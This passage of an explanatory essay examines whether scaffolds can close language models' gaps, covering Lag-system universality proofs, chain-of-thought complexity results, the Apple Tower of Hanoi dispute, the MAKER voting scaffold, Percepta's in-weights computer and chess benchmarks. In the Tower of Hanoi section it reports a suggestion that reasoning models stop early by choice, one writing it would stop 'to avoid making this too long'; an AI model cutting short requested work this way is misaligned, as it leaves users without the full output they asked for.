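| 4 | d a | d | a b* c d |

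After four steps the letters are back in their original order and the mark has moved from c to b. The system read at most two symbols at a time.

Moving the mark to the right takes many more steps, because under these rules it only travels left. It has to go almost all the way round the string to reach its right-hand neighbor, and further marks have to record where it started and when it should stop. For a string of n symbols, one step of the Turing machine takes 2n steps of the Lag system if the head moves left, and n(n − 1)² + 3n steps if it moves right within the existing string. With 10 symbols, that is 20 steps to go left and 840 to go right. With 1,000 symbols, it is 2,000 and about 998 million. Each Lag system step is a separate call to the model, so at one call per second, a single move to the right in the 1,000-symbol string would take more than 31 years.

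Translating U₁₅,₂ into a Lag system produced 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Each symbol combines a tape symbol, a machine state and a mark. Sixteen of the rules output two symbols instead of one, which makes the string longer. Schuurmans and colleagues show that the system would not be universal without these rules, because the string would always keep its original length. They found a system prompt, a fixed text placed before every input, that got Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply all 2,027 rules correctly.

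The result needs no separate memory store and no code to interpret the model's output, but a small scaffold outside the network still has to keep the growing string, move the window along it and put the system prompt in front of each pair of symbols.

### Llama 4 and networks that nobody has trained

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the Lag system to 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. They had previously confirmed their result with a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google withdrew that model, so nobody could check the result any more. They repeated the work with a version of Meta's Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download. An automated search used reports of which rules the model had got wrong to find a system prompt with which Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

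The prompt contains all the rules, so for each call Llama 4 has to find the current pair of symbols in a long list and copy out the right answer. This takes accuracy, but none of the knowledge or reasoning that people use language models for.

Lewandowski and colleagues then did the same with untrained networks, whose random weights stayed fixed throughout. Such a network can't follow a written prompt, so the researchers trained two other networks, an encoder and a decoder, to find a code for the 249 symbols. The encoder turned each symbol into a list of numbers, the random network processed the lists for two symbols, and the decoder turned the result back into a symbol. Training adjusted the code until the random network's outputs matched all 1,857 rules.

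This worked for three kinds of network: one with the attention layers that transformers use, one that updates an internal state as it reads, and one that adjusts some of its own weights during each input. Each kind had to exceed a different minimum size. With lists of 64 numbers, the search succeeded from all 30 random starting points, sometimes within 1,000 rounds of training. These experiments support a 2024 conjecture by Schuurmans and colleagues that nearly all untrained language models are universal.

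Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training gives a model its programmability, not its computational power. They define programmability as the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behavior. People can program a trained model in English, but they need a computer search to find the code that programs an untrained one.

### From "universal" to "only engineering"

These results suggest an argument for the add-on view. If reasoning, planning and learning are procedures that some computer could carry out, a universal machine can carry them out too. Llama 4 with enough memory is a universal machine. For each ability it lacks, there is therefore some program that would supply it, so closing the gaps is a matter of engineering.

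The argument is sound up to its last step, provided that a computer can do all these things. The last step doesn't follow, because closing an engineering gap takes only known components, and the argument shows only that a suitable program exists, even if nobody knows what it is.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result: there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each. This result has the same limitation, which is that the right prompt still has to be found. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and the right one may be much longer. The search for Llama 4's prompt succeeded partly because the researchers knew the correct output for all 1,857 rules and could feed its errors back into the search. No such list of correct outputs exists for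 running a hospital department. Lewandowski and colleagues say that prompts are hard to find when they have to be long and have little structure.

Universality is also poor evidence of a system's abilities, because systems with almost none can be universal. The untrained networks are one example. Schuurmans and colleagues show that a 4-gram model, which is a table for predicting each word from the three before it, can imitate any Turing machine if the table is filled in the right way and the model is run as they ran Gemini. A person with a rule book and unlimited paper could do the same without knowing what the symbols meant. Llama 4 can answer questions about the French Revolution and an untrained network can't, but both are universal, so universality doesn't explain the difference. Nor can we use it to predict which of Llama 4's remaining gaps a module would close.

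The proofs also assume unlimited memory and time. No physical computer has these, so a laptop is universal only in the same idealized sense. Universality doesn't determine how much a system can do with the memory and time available, which is what people care about in practice. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that the resources a computation needs limit what anyone can get a model to do. The proofs also require a model to give the same answer to the same input every time. Millidge points out that commercial models' answers can vary even with random token selection turned off, and in long computations small errors build up.

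A transformer can at least run programs quickly. Tzamos (2026) and others at the company Percepta built a computer inside one. Their system translates C programs into tokens, and the transformer executes millions of steps within seconds without calling an outside tool. The Lag system is slow because it was designed to make a proof possible with existing models.

The theorems show that if any computer could close a gap, the gap is not fundamental in the sense of computability. They also show that a finite context window is no barrier in principle if the model can keep reading from and writing to a longer string. Even fixed weights do not rule out learning altogether, because a memory store could hold the weights of a second network and the model could work through the arithmetic of training it, one step at a time. The second network would do the learning, though, and as the discussion of *You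 can't imitation learn how to continual learn* points out, a model can emulate a machine without understanding what the machine is doing.

### Who writes the program

A new processor can't play chess until someone installs a chess engine such as Stockfish. It can then beat any human player, but the skill came from Stockfish's developers. The same applies to a language model that executes a program step by step. In the 2023 experiment, Neary and Woods designed the machine and Schuurmans wrote the prompts. Someone would also have had to write a program on the tape for the system to do anything useful. When Percepta's transformer runs a C program, the ability to solve the problem comes from whoever wrote the program.

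For the untrained networks, searching for a code took the place of writing a program. The code assigns 64 numbers to each of 249 symbols and a stop signal, and the search fitted all 16,000 numbers to the rules. The random network provided a way of combining two symbols, but the search had to find lists of numbers for which its random combinations gave the right results. More generally, if a model is treated as a processor, any ability it lacks has to be in the program, and someone still has to put it there.

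Unlike a processor, a language model can perform a skilled task, such as summarizing a complaint, in response to a single instruction. The scaffolds that engineers build depend on these skills, whereas the universality proofs use the model only to look up rules. It is more useful to ask whether a scaffold can build a missing ability out of operations the model already does well than to ask whether the model is universal.

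Nobody knows the answer in general. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Millidge notes that natural language operations have no known equivalent, and that there may be no complete set of basic operations for them. The book summary is easy to divide into steps. But if a model is bad at noticing which remark in a meeting will matter a month later, fixing this with a scaffold would require someone to divide the noticing into smaller operations, and people who are good at it generally can't say how they do it.

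Lewandowski and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the reported failures of language models do not reveal a computational limit. They cite studies which report that the models can't plan, can't reason logically or mathematically, and can't correct their own mistakes without outside help. They argue that a suitable prompt must exist for anything computable, so the researchers behind these studies have only failed to find it.

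One failure with one prompt proves little. Models that got sums wrong when they had to answer immediately did much better once they could write out the steps. But if we blame every failure on the prompt, we must also blame it for an untrained network's inability to translate French, and no experiment could show that a system lacks an ability. A prompt can also succeed by supplying the missing ability. If a researcher writes out a complete planning algorithm and the model follows it line by line, most of the planning ability came from the researcher.

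One way to compare scaffolds is by how much the writer of the prompt had to know. The instruction to think step by step contains no information about the problem, so if it leads to a correct solution, the model must already have had most of what it needed. At the other extreme, the list of 1,857 rules contains every answer. Most scaffolds fall in between. AutoGPT's loop, for example, told the model to divide a goal into subgoals but left it to choose them.

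Programmability also does not fit the add-on view especially well. Lewandowski and colleagues say that prompting techniques such as worked examples and scratchpads can improve it, but they also credit much of the improvement to further training on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. If a model lacks an ability because it is hard to program, and training makes it easier to program, then a better memory store may do little to close the gap.

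Defenders of the add-on view can reasonably reply that the model can write the program itself. By late 2026, leading models can turn a description into a large working program. Meijer already describes the model as making up its program while running it, and suggests that users save successful sequences of tool calls as new tools. Lewandowski and colleagues similarly describe reasoning models as searching for better prompts on their own. A model that can build its own tools might fill gaps that no engineer had listed, which would also ease the problem with premise 2.

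How well this works depends on whether the model can tell a good program from a bad one. If it writes a program to sort lists, it can run it on a thousand lists and check the order. If it writes a program to choose between job applicants, it may take years to find out whether the choices were good, and nobody will learn how the rejected applicants would have done. So the reply is most convincing for abilities that can be tested quickly and clearly, and weakest for much of what people call judgement.

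Untrained networks are just as universal as trained ones, but they can't write programs, so that ability comes from training. A trained model could even write a program that trains another network. This may be the most promising way to get an ability that nobody can specify, because developers got language models in much the same way. But closing a gap like that would take a new network and a successful research project, which is much more than connecting known components to an existing model.

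## Scratchpads and long step-by-step computation

The universality proofs do not establish how well a real model carries out a long procedure. Researchers have studied this most closely for the scratchpad, by proving theorems about what written steps make possible and by testing models on puzzles that take hundreds or thousands of moves.

### Why one forward pass runs out of steps

A forward pass can do a large amount of arithmetic in parallel because each layer processes all the tokens at once. But each layer needs the output of the one before it, so a model with 100 layers can do only about 100 rounds of computation in sequence, whether the text is ten tokens long or a million. This limit is called the model's serial depth.

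Many long tasks need very few sequential steps. For example, a network can check whether a candidate won a majority of a million votes by adding up the votes in parallel. In other tasks, each step needs the result of the one before, and a long enough chain of these steps will exceed any fixed number of layers.

A scratchpad removes the limit because each new pass starts from the results written so far and can use all the layers again. Adding layers requires training a new model, but an existing model can write more steps whenever a problem needs them.

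The written tokens have to contain the intermediate results, however. In an earlier experiment by Wei and others, a model wrote a row of dots as long as a worked solution and did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave it extra forward passes but stored nothing for later passes to use.

### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists describe the limit on a single pass with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, and a depth that stays the same for every n. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

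Earlier proofs had shown that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power different numbers of written steps add.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with working memory of about log n |
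| About n | Everything a finite automaton can solve, and some harder problems |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so by the second row, 20 written steps add little for an input of a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem for which so few steps would help. A number of steps proportional to the input length makes a clear difference, because the model can then update a running state after each token it reads. They also point out that the last row allows more steps than are feasible in practice, since running a large model for n² or n³ passes quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

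The claim that written steps add power depends on widely believed conjectures, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper with the logarithm of the input length. The proofs of what transformers can do also assume an idealized network, in which each attention head spreads its weight equally over some tokens and gives the rest none, and numerical precision increases slowly with the length of the text.

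*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a more realistic model of arithmetic, in which the network rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. This limits a single pass to the weaker class AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the MAJORITY gate, so for long enough inputs it can't compute whether the number of 1s is odd or even. With T written steps, however, such a transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates. It computes one gate per token by looking up the gate's two inputs among the earlier tokens and writing the output.

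In this proof, the transformer's weights already contain the list of gates and their connections, and the weights may differ for each input length. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that an existing model has them. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still put transformers without a scratchpad inside TC⁰.

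### Five cups and a long list of swaps

The problem of the five cups shows the difference in detail. Label the cups A to E and let the text list the swaps by position. With a scratchpad, the model can proceed like this:

| Swap | Positions exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | B E D A C |

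For each line, the model only has to find the next swap in the list and copy five letters with two of them exchanged, so the thousandth line requires no more serial depth than the first.

A model that must answer in one pass can't write down any of these orders. Nor can it rely on counting how often each swap occurs, because the sequence matters. Starting from A B C D E, swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 4 gives C B D A E, but making the same swaps in reverse gives D B A C E.

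The network can process the list faster than one swap at a time by combining swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while also combining 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. It then combines those rearrangements in pairs until one is left. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20, so a deep network could in principle handle a thousand swaps in one pass, if it had learned this method in training. But every doubling of the list adds a round, and if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no cleverer method lets a fixed number of layers handle lists of every length. This limit applies only with five or more cups, because the possible rearrangements of four or fewer have a simpler structure that constant-depth circuits can use.

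Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this problem in which each step could rearrange all five items. The networks that wrote down the running order learned the task well. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five items. Li and colleagues also trained some networks to predict the running order at each point in the input, without letting them write it down and read it back. These networks received the same extra information in training but still failed, so the scratchpad's advantage came from the extra serial steps, not from more detailed teaching. Shallow networks trained to predict running results without writing them down did well on inputs of moderate length when the task was adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, which needs little serial depth.

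### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In their 2021 experiments, Nye and colleagues tested scratchpads on computer programs as well as addition. Language models could already write programs but struggled to work out what a program would do when it ran, and training them to use a scratchpad made them much better at this. Other researchers soon got many of the same benefits without special training, by showing a model a few worked examples or just telling it to think step by step.

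Developers later used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train models to write long chains of thought. These reasoning models did much better at mathematics and programming. It was less clear whether they could follow a procedure for as long as a problem required.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported that reasoning models could not reliably carry out long step-by-step computations. It tested the models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

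To solve the Tower of Hanoi with N disks, a player must move the smaller N − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the others back on top of it. The shortest solution for N disks therefore takes twice as many moves as for N − 1, plus one, for a total of 2ᴺ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models had to write out every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point they also wrote less before answering, although they had used only part of their allowance of up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution procedure in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but accuracy did not improve. They concluded that the models might face fundamental barriers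 to general reasoning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment had measured how much text a model could output. Each move takes about ten tokens, so 13 disks need about 82,000, more than the models could produce. This limit doesn't explain failures at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the hard limit and suggested that models choose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

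Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, and that a decision to save space would not make a model play a wrong move so early. This is a strong answer to the objection about length, but they still removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Lawsen also showed that some of Apple's tests on another puzzle, River Crossing, were impossible. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the models were marked wrong for not finding a solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases. The models still failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

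In a last experiment, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were correct, and the models needed fewer than 5,000 tokens. A correct program prints all 32,767 moves, and a model connected to a code interpreter can run it, so an ordinary tool closes the gap for this puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that allowing tools would defeat the purpose of the test. They compared it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to know whether the student understands the method. They added that standard programs for the puzzle probably appear in the training data, so a model might reproduce one from memory.

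The two sides were partly answering different questions. The program is enough for an employer who needs the moves, but it doesn't show whether a model can follow a long procedure without help. The Apple results on that question remain valid for the models tested. Still, failing to carry out a procedure is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand it, since many people who know how the puzzle works would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

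Later models have also had trouble with long puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The models did well on small versions, but their accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones, often by more than 50%. Writing more did not reliably help. Newer models had replaced these by late 2026, and the drop probably now comes at larger puzzle sizes.

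### How small errors add up

A small, steady error rate is enough to produce a sudden collapse, without any special cause. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of earlier moves, and one wrong move ruins the solution. It then solves the puzzle with probability p raised to the power 2ᴺ − 1.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
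|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 4% |

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 77% with eight disks to under 2% with 12. Cutting its error rate to a tenth would make it likely to solve the ten-disk puzzle, which it would otherwise probably fail.

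Utsho and colleagues expected a model that really reasons to get worse gradually, so they took an abrupt drop as a sign that a model relies on superficial patterns. But they also give the formula above and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. The drop alone therefore doesn't show whether a model reasons with occasional slips or matches patterns.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy per move seems to have fallen as the puzzle grew, so a constant error rate does not fully explain Apple's results. Its near-perfect record with five disks suggests an accuracy of around 99.9% per move or better, which would let it solve most eight-disk puzzles, but it was starting to fail at that size. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12. Its accuracy may have fallen because it had more text to keep track of or because it took shortcuts when the solution looked long.

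Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. It still collapsed at eight disks, though it did slightly better when it chose tokens randomly, solving 18.2% of attempts. But the test doesn't rule out errors that build up, because the most probable token can also be wrong. If that happens once in the eight-disk puzzle, the model will make the same mistake in the same place on nearly every attempt.

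*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which models had to give the first part of the solution to a ten-disk puzzle. The researchers shuffled the labels on the disks so that a memorized solution would not help, and they supplied a rule for finding which disk to move: write the number of the move in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. As the researchers asked for more moves, accuracy fell along the curve they expected from small random errors. This supports the view that the models understood the rule but sometimes made mistakes in applying it.

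### A million moves without a mistake

Engineers have long used error correction to get reliable results from unreliable parts, and Millidge had expected language models to need some form of it too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, MAKER, which solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, a task that takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, with no outside tools. Without error correction, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would have essentially no chance of solving the puzzle.

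MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each call contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the scaffold puts that position into the next call. Each call leaves out the thousands of earlier moves, so they can't distract the model or take up space in its context window. At ten tokens a move, the full solution would fill about ten of the largest current context windows.

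Splitting up the task lets the scaffold correct each move before going on, though there are still more than a million steps where the model can slip. MAKER samples the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. In the 20-disk run, k was three, so the scaffold accepted a move if the first three replies agreed. If the first reply was wrong and the rest were right, it needed five replies to reach a lead of four to one.

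Meyerson and colleagues calculated how well this works in the hardest case, where all the wrong replies agree with one another. If each reply is right with probability p, the right answer wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The chance of completing s moves is this number raised to the power s. At p = 99.9%, a larger lead greatly increases that chance.

| Lead required | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
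|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Even if the model were right only 90% of the time, requiring a lead of eight votes would give it a better than 95% chance of finishing. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

Voting on larger pieces of work would be far less efficient. If each reply covered a hundred moves, two replies would agree only if all hundred matched, so a small chance of error in each move would make agreement much rarer. Meyerson and colleagues found that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per reply.

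The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a position confuses the model every time, more votes will only confirm the wrong move. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two separate runs never erred on the same move, but in the full solution a few moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To deal with this, MAKER discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format. Long replies often came from a model reasoning in circles, and those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

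The experiment is strong evidence that errors in long computations can be an engineering problem. A small model succeeded where much more advanced ones had failed because the scaffold kept track of the disks and took a vote on every move. The case was also very favorable, since the researchers gave the model the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. Every step had exactly one right answer under that strategy, so the scaffold could count votes by matching identical replies. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could have produced the same moves almost at once. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model could carry out instructions, and deliberately did not test whether it could come up with the ideas behind them.

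### A computer inside the weights

MAKER gets exact results by repeatedly checking an unreliable model, whereas the transformer that Percepta's *Field Notes* announced on March 11, 2026 runs C programs by executing each step exactly. Percepta's system is a practical version of an idea in the 2023 paper *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, which described how to choose a transformer's weights so that it works as a simple computer when run in a loop.

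*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that runs C programs. Software translates the program into WebAssembly, a set of simple instructions that web browsers also use. The transformer's weights contain an interpreter for these instructions. To add 3 and 5, the transformer reads two instructions that supply the numbers and one that adds them. It then writes a line for each step, with the values 3, 5 and 8, and outputs 8. Each instruction takes at most five tokens, and the transformer produces more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor.

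The written steps serve as the computer's memory. A normal computer can overwrite a stored value, but a transformer can only add to its text, so whenever the program needs a value the transformer has to find the place where it last wrote it. Percepta does this with a neat piece of geometry. It represents storage location j by the pair of numbers (2j, −j²). To look up location i, an attention head uses the pair (i, 1) and picks the entry with the largest inner product:

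2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

The right-hand side is largest when j equals i, so the head always finds the right location. Because each entry is a point on a plane, the system can also organize the points to avoid comparing the query with every one. The time for a lookup then grows with the logarithm of the text's length, rather than in proportion to it as in an ordinary transformer.

In one demonstration, the transformer ran a Sudoku-solving program and completed a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes. When the solver tries a number and finds a contradiction, it can write that it is returning to an earlier position, without erasing anything. Some researchers had argued that models which write one token at a time are unsuited to Sudoku because they can't take back an early mistake. The demonstration shows that a model can do long, exact computation while writing token by token, so the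 errors of ordinary models must have some other cause.

In Percepta's design, the computation happens inside the transformer, and every intermediate step is visible. Tzamos contrasts this with giving a model a code interpreter. He argues that a model that hands its calculations to a tool still can't calculate, just as people still can't fly although they have built airplanes. Both arrangements run a program and return the same result, so whether the difference matters depends on the purpose.

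The transformer is also tiny, with seven layers and only 36 numbers to represent each token, far too few for a general language model. Tzamos suggests pairing such a network with a larger model that would do the planning, or building programs directly into a larger model's weights. It is an open question how capable a large model would be if all its attention heads had to work in two dimensions, as the fast lookup requires.

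### Knowing what to write

A scratchpad lets a model carry out as many sequential steps as it has room for and store the state of the problem between them. The model also needs a procedure that determines what to write next. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the procedure is in the weights; in MAKER, it is in the prompt; and in Percepta's system, a programmer wrote it. A model in ordinary use has to reproduce a suitable procedure from training or generate a new one.

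In the Apple puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. The three-pair version of River Crossing has a far shorter solution, so the number of steps can't have been the obstacle. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move, whereas River Crossing usually requires a player to try different crossings and look ahead. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are also rare on the web and that the models had therefore seen few solutions.

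A scratchpad can also help a model find a procedure. The model can write down an idea, test it on a small case and try another if it fails, as reasoning models routinely do. For some problems, the number of possibilities grows too fast for this to work. In Blocks World, another of the Apple puzzles, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, and Lawsen notes that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient method exists for such problems. If so, a scratchpad wouldn't provide one, because a transformer that writes polynomially many steps has exactly the power of an efficient computer program. People and ordinary computers face the same difficulty, so it isn't specific to language models.

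Meyerson and colleagues have begun to automate the search for a procedure. In early experiments, some calls to the model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, a task that people already know how to divide into small steps with definite answers. A model planning a company's move to a new country would have to find its own steps, and separate attempts at many of those steps might never agree on an answer.

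## Chess engines: what a model gains by handing over a task

A model that lacks a good procedure for a task can sometimes pass the whole task to a program that has one. Chess is a convenient test of this, because researchers can also measure how well a model plays without an engine.

### How well models play without an engine

The website chessbenchllm has language models play full games against one another and against engines of known strength. Before each move, a model receives the position as a FEN and as a board drawn in text characters, along with the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. It replies with one move. If the move is illegal, the model gets a second try, and another illegal move loses the game. The ratings approximate those that people earn in slow games on Lichess, a free chess site. In mid-November 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* included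 these players:

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
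| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Program that moves at random | | 400 (fixed) | | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 378 | 258–498 | 38 | 97.2% |

A Lichess rating of 2243 corresponds very roughly to 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That is the level of a strong club player, well below the 2500 a grandmaster needs. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is based on only 13 games, and the site's author expects models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting an opponent's systematic weaknesses.

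Language models have improved quickly at chess. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 of them and found that only the strongest reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a rating of 758. But chess skill doesn't closely follow general ability. On chessbenchllm, GPT-5.5 plays about as badly as a program that moves at random, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a far less capable model from 2023, reaches 1643. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after GPT-5.5 and rates about 1,600 points higher without using an engine.

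Language models look weaker on another test, ChessBench. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of its leaderboards that Claude wrote in July 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first with a rating of 1149 and GPT-5.5 second with 1119. Gemini 3.1 Pro also led on accuracy, a measure of move quality, with 0.740 out of 1. Ratings from separate groups of players aren't directly comparable, and the two tests also rank the models differently.

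ChessBench also reports a "coherence" score, the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the limit is 19%. These results are closer to chessbenchllm's figures than they look, because each game has many moves. If 99.7% of a model's moves are legal and its errors are independent, it has an 11% chance of trying at least one illegal move in a game where it moves 40 times.

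Claude's summary concludes that models fail to maintain an adequate internal picture of the board. Its main evidence is that Claude Opus's rate of legal moves rose from 8% to 73% when it was given a list of the legal moves. However, every Claude Opus model on chessbenchllm made at least 85% of its moves legally on the first try, so the 8% probably depends heavily on how the test presented the game. Claude Opus may also have had trouble with the answer format, since 27% of its moves were still illegal when it had the list.

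*Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, avoids the problem of memorized games by generating new positions. A program played six random moves for each side, let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength, then looked for positions with a single best move that the weakened engine had missed. In December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of the 100 puzzles. By late November 2026, the best score was 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The top two, with US ratings of 2400 and 2035, solved 75% of a sample that was slightly harder than the full set. The best models are now probably about as good as these two players at finding a single strong move.

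### The move and the reasons for it

With Stockfish attached, even the weakest model in the table would play better than any grandmaster, provided that it copied every position correctly. Without the engine, it would play as badly as before. Stockfish gives the model a move for each position. A player who could find that move unaided could usually do related things too, such as explain it to a beginner or adapt when the rules change.

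In the endgame described earlier, Stockfish moved Black's king to g3 and reported mate in three, but its output didn't explain why the move works. The king on g3 guards g2 and h2, so White's king on h1 can't leave the edge of the board, and Black threatens checkmate by moving the rook from d2 to d1. If White takes the pawn on e4, Black's rook still goes to d1, White's rook has to block on e1, and Black takes it with checkmate. A beginner who understands this can look for the same pattern in other games.

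In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can supply this missing part. They asked models to explain 325 moves to an intermediate player, first without help and then with tools that could look up attacked squares, check whether moves were legal and run Stockfish. GPT-5.4 then split each explanation into small claims and checked them with the same tools. For 125 of the moves, the researchers also had a list of the ideas that expert commentators considered important.

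| Model | False claims without tools | With tools | Expert ideas covered without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

The tools helped GPT-5.4 most with telling good moves from bad ones. The test included 41 clearly bad moves and 224 sound ones. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 moves, but only five of them were bad. With tools, it caught all 41 bad moves and wrongly criticized two sound ones. Hebbar and colleagues also used Stockfish to decide which moves were bad, so the result mostly shows that a model can pass on the engine's evaluations.

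Explanations improved less evenly. With the tools, GPT-5.4 made less than half as many false claims but covered no more of the experts' ideas, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro covered many more. Accurate facts about the board can therefore help a model find the point of a move, but the model still has to choose the facts that matter. Most of the remaining errors were tactical, such as overlooking a defense. The coverage figures are probably too low, because an explanation got no credit for a sound idea that the expert hadn't mentioned, and GPT-5.4 as a judge gave credit less readily than human judges did.

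In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) judged explanations by how well people played with them. They gave o3 a small tree of Stockfish's analysis, with the best move for one side and the three strongest replies at each of the opponent's turns, and asked it to describe the strategy in words. Thirty university students then played through puzzles with no help, with o3's description or with the solution from a chess manual. Each score below is the student's chance of winning from the final position, estimated from Stockfish's evaluation.

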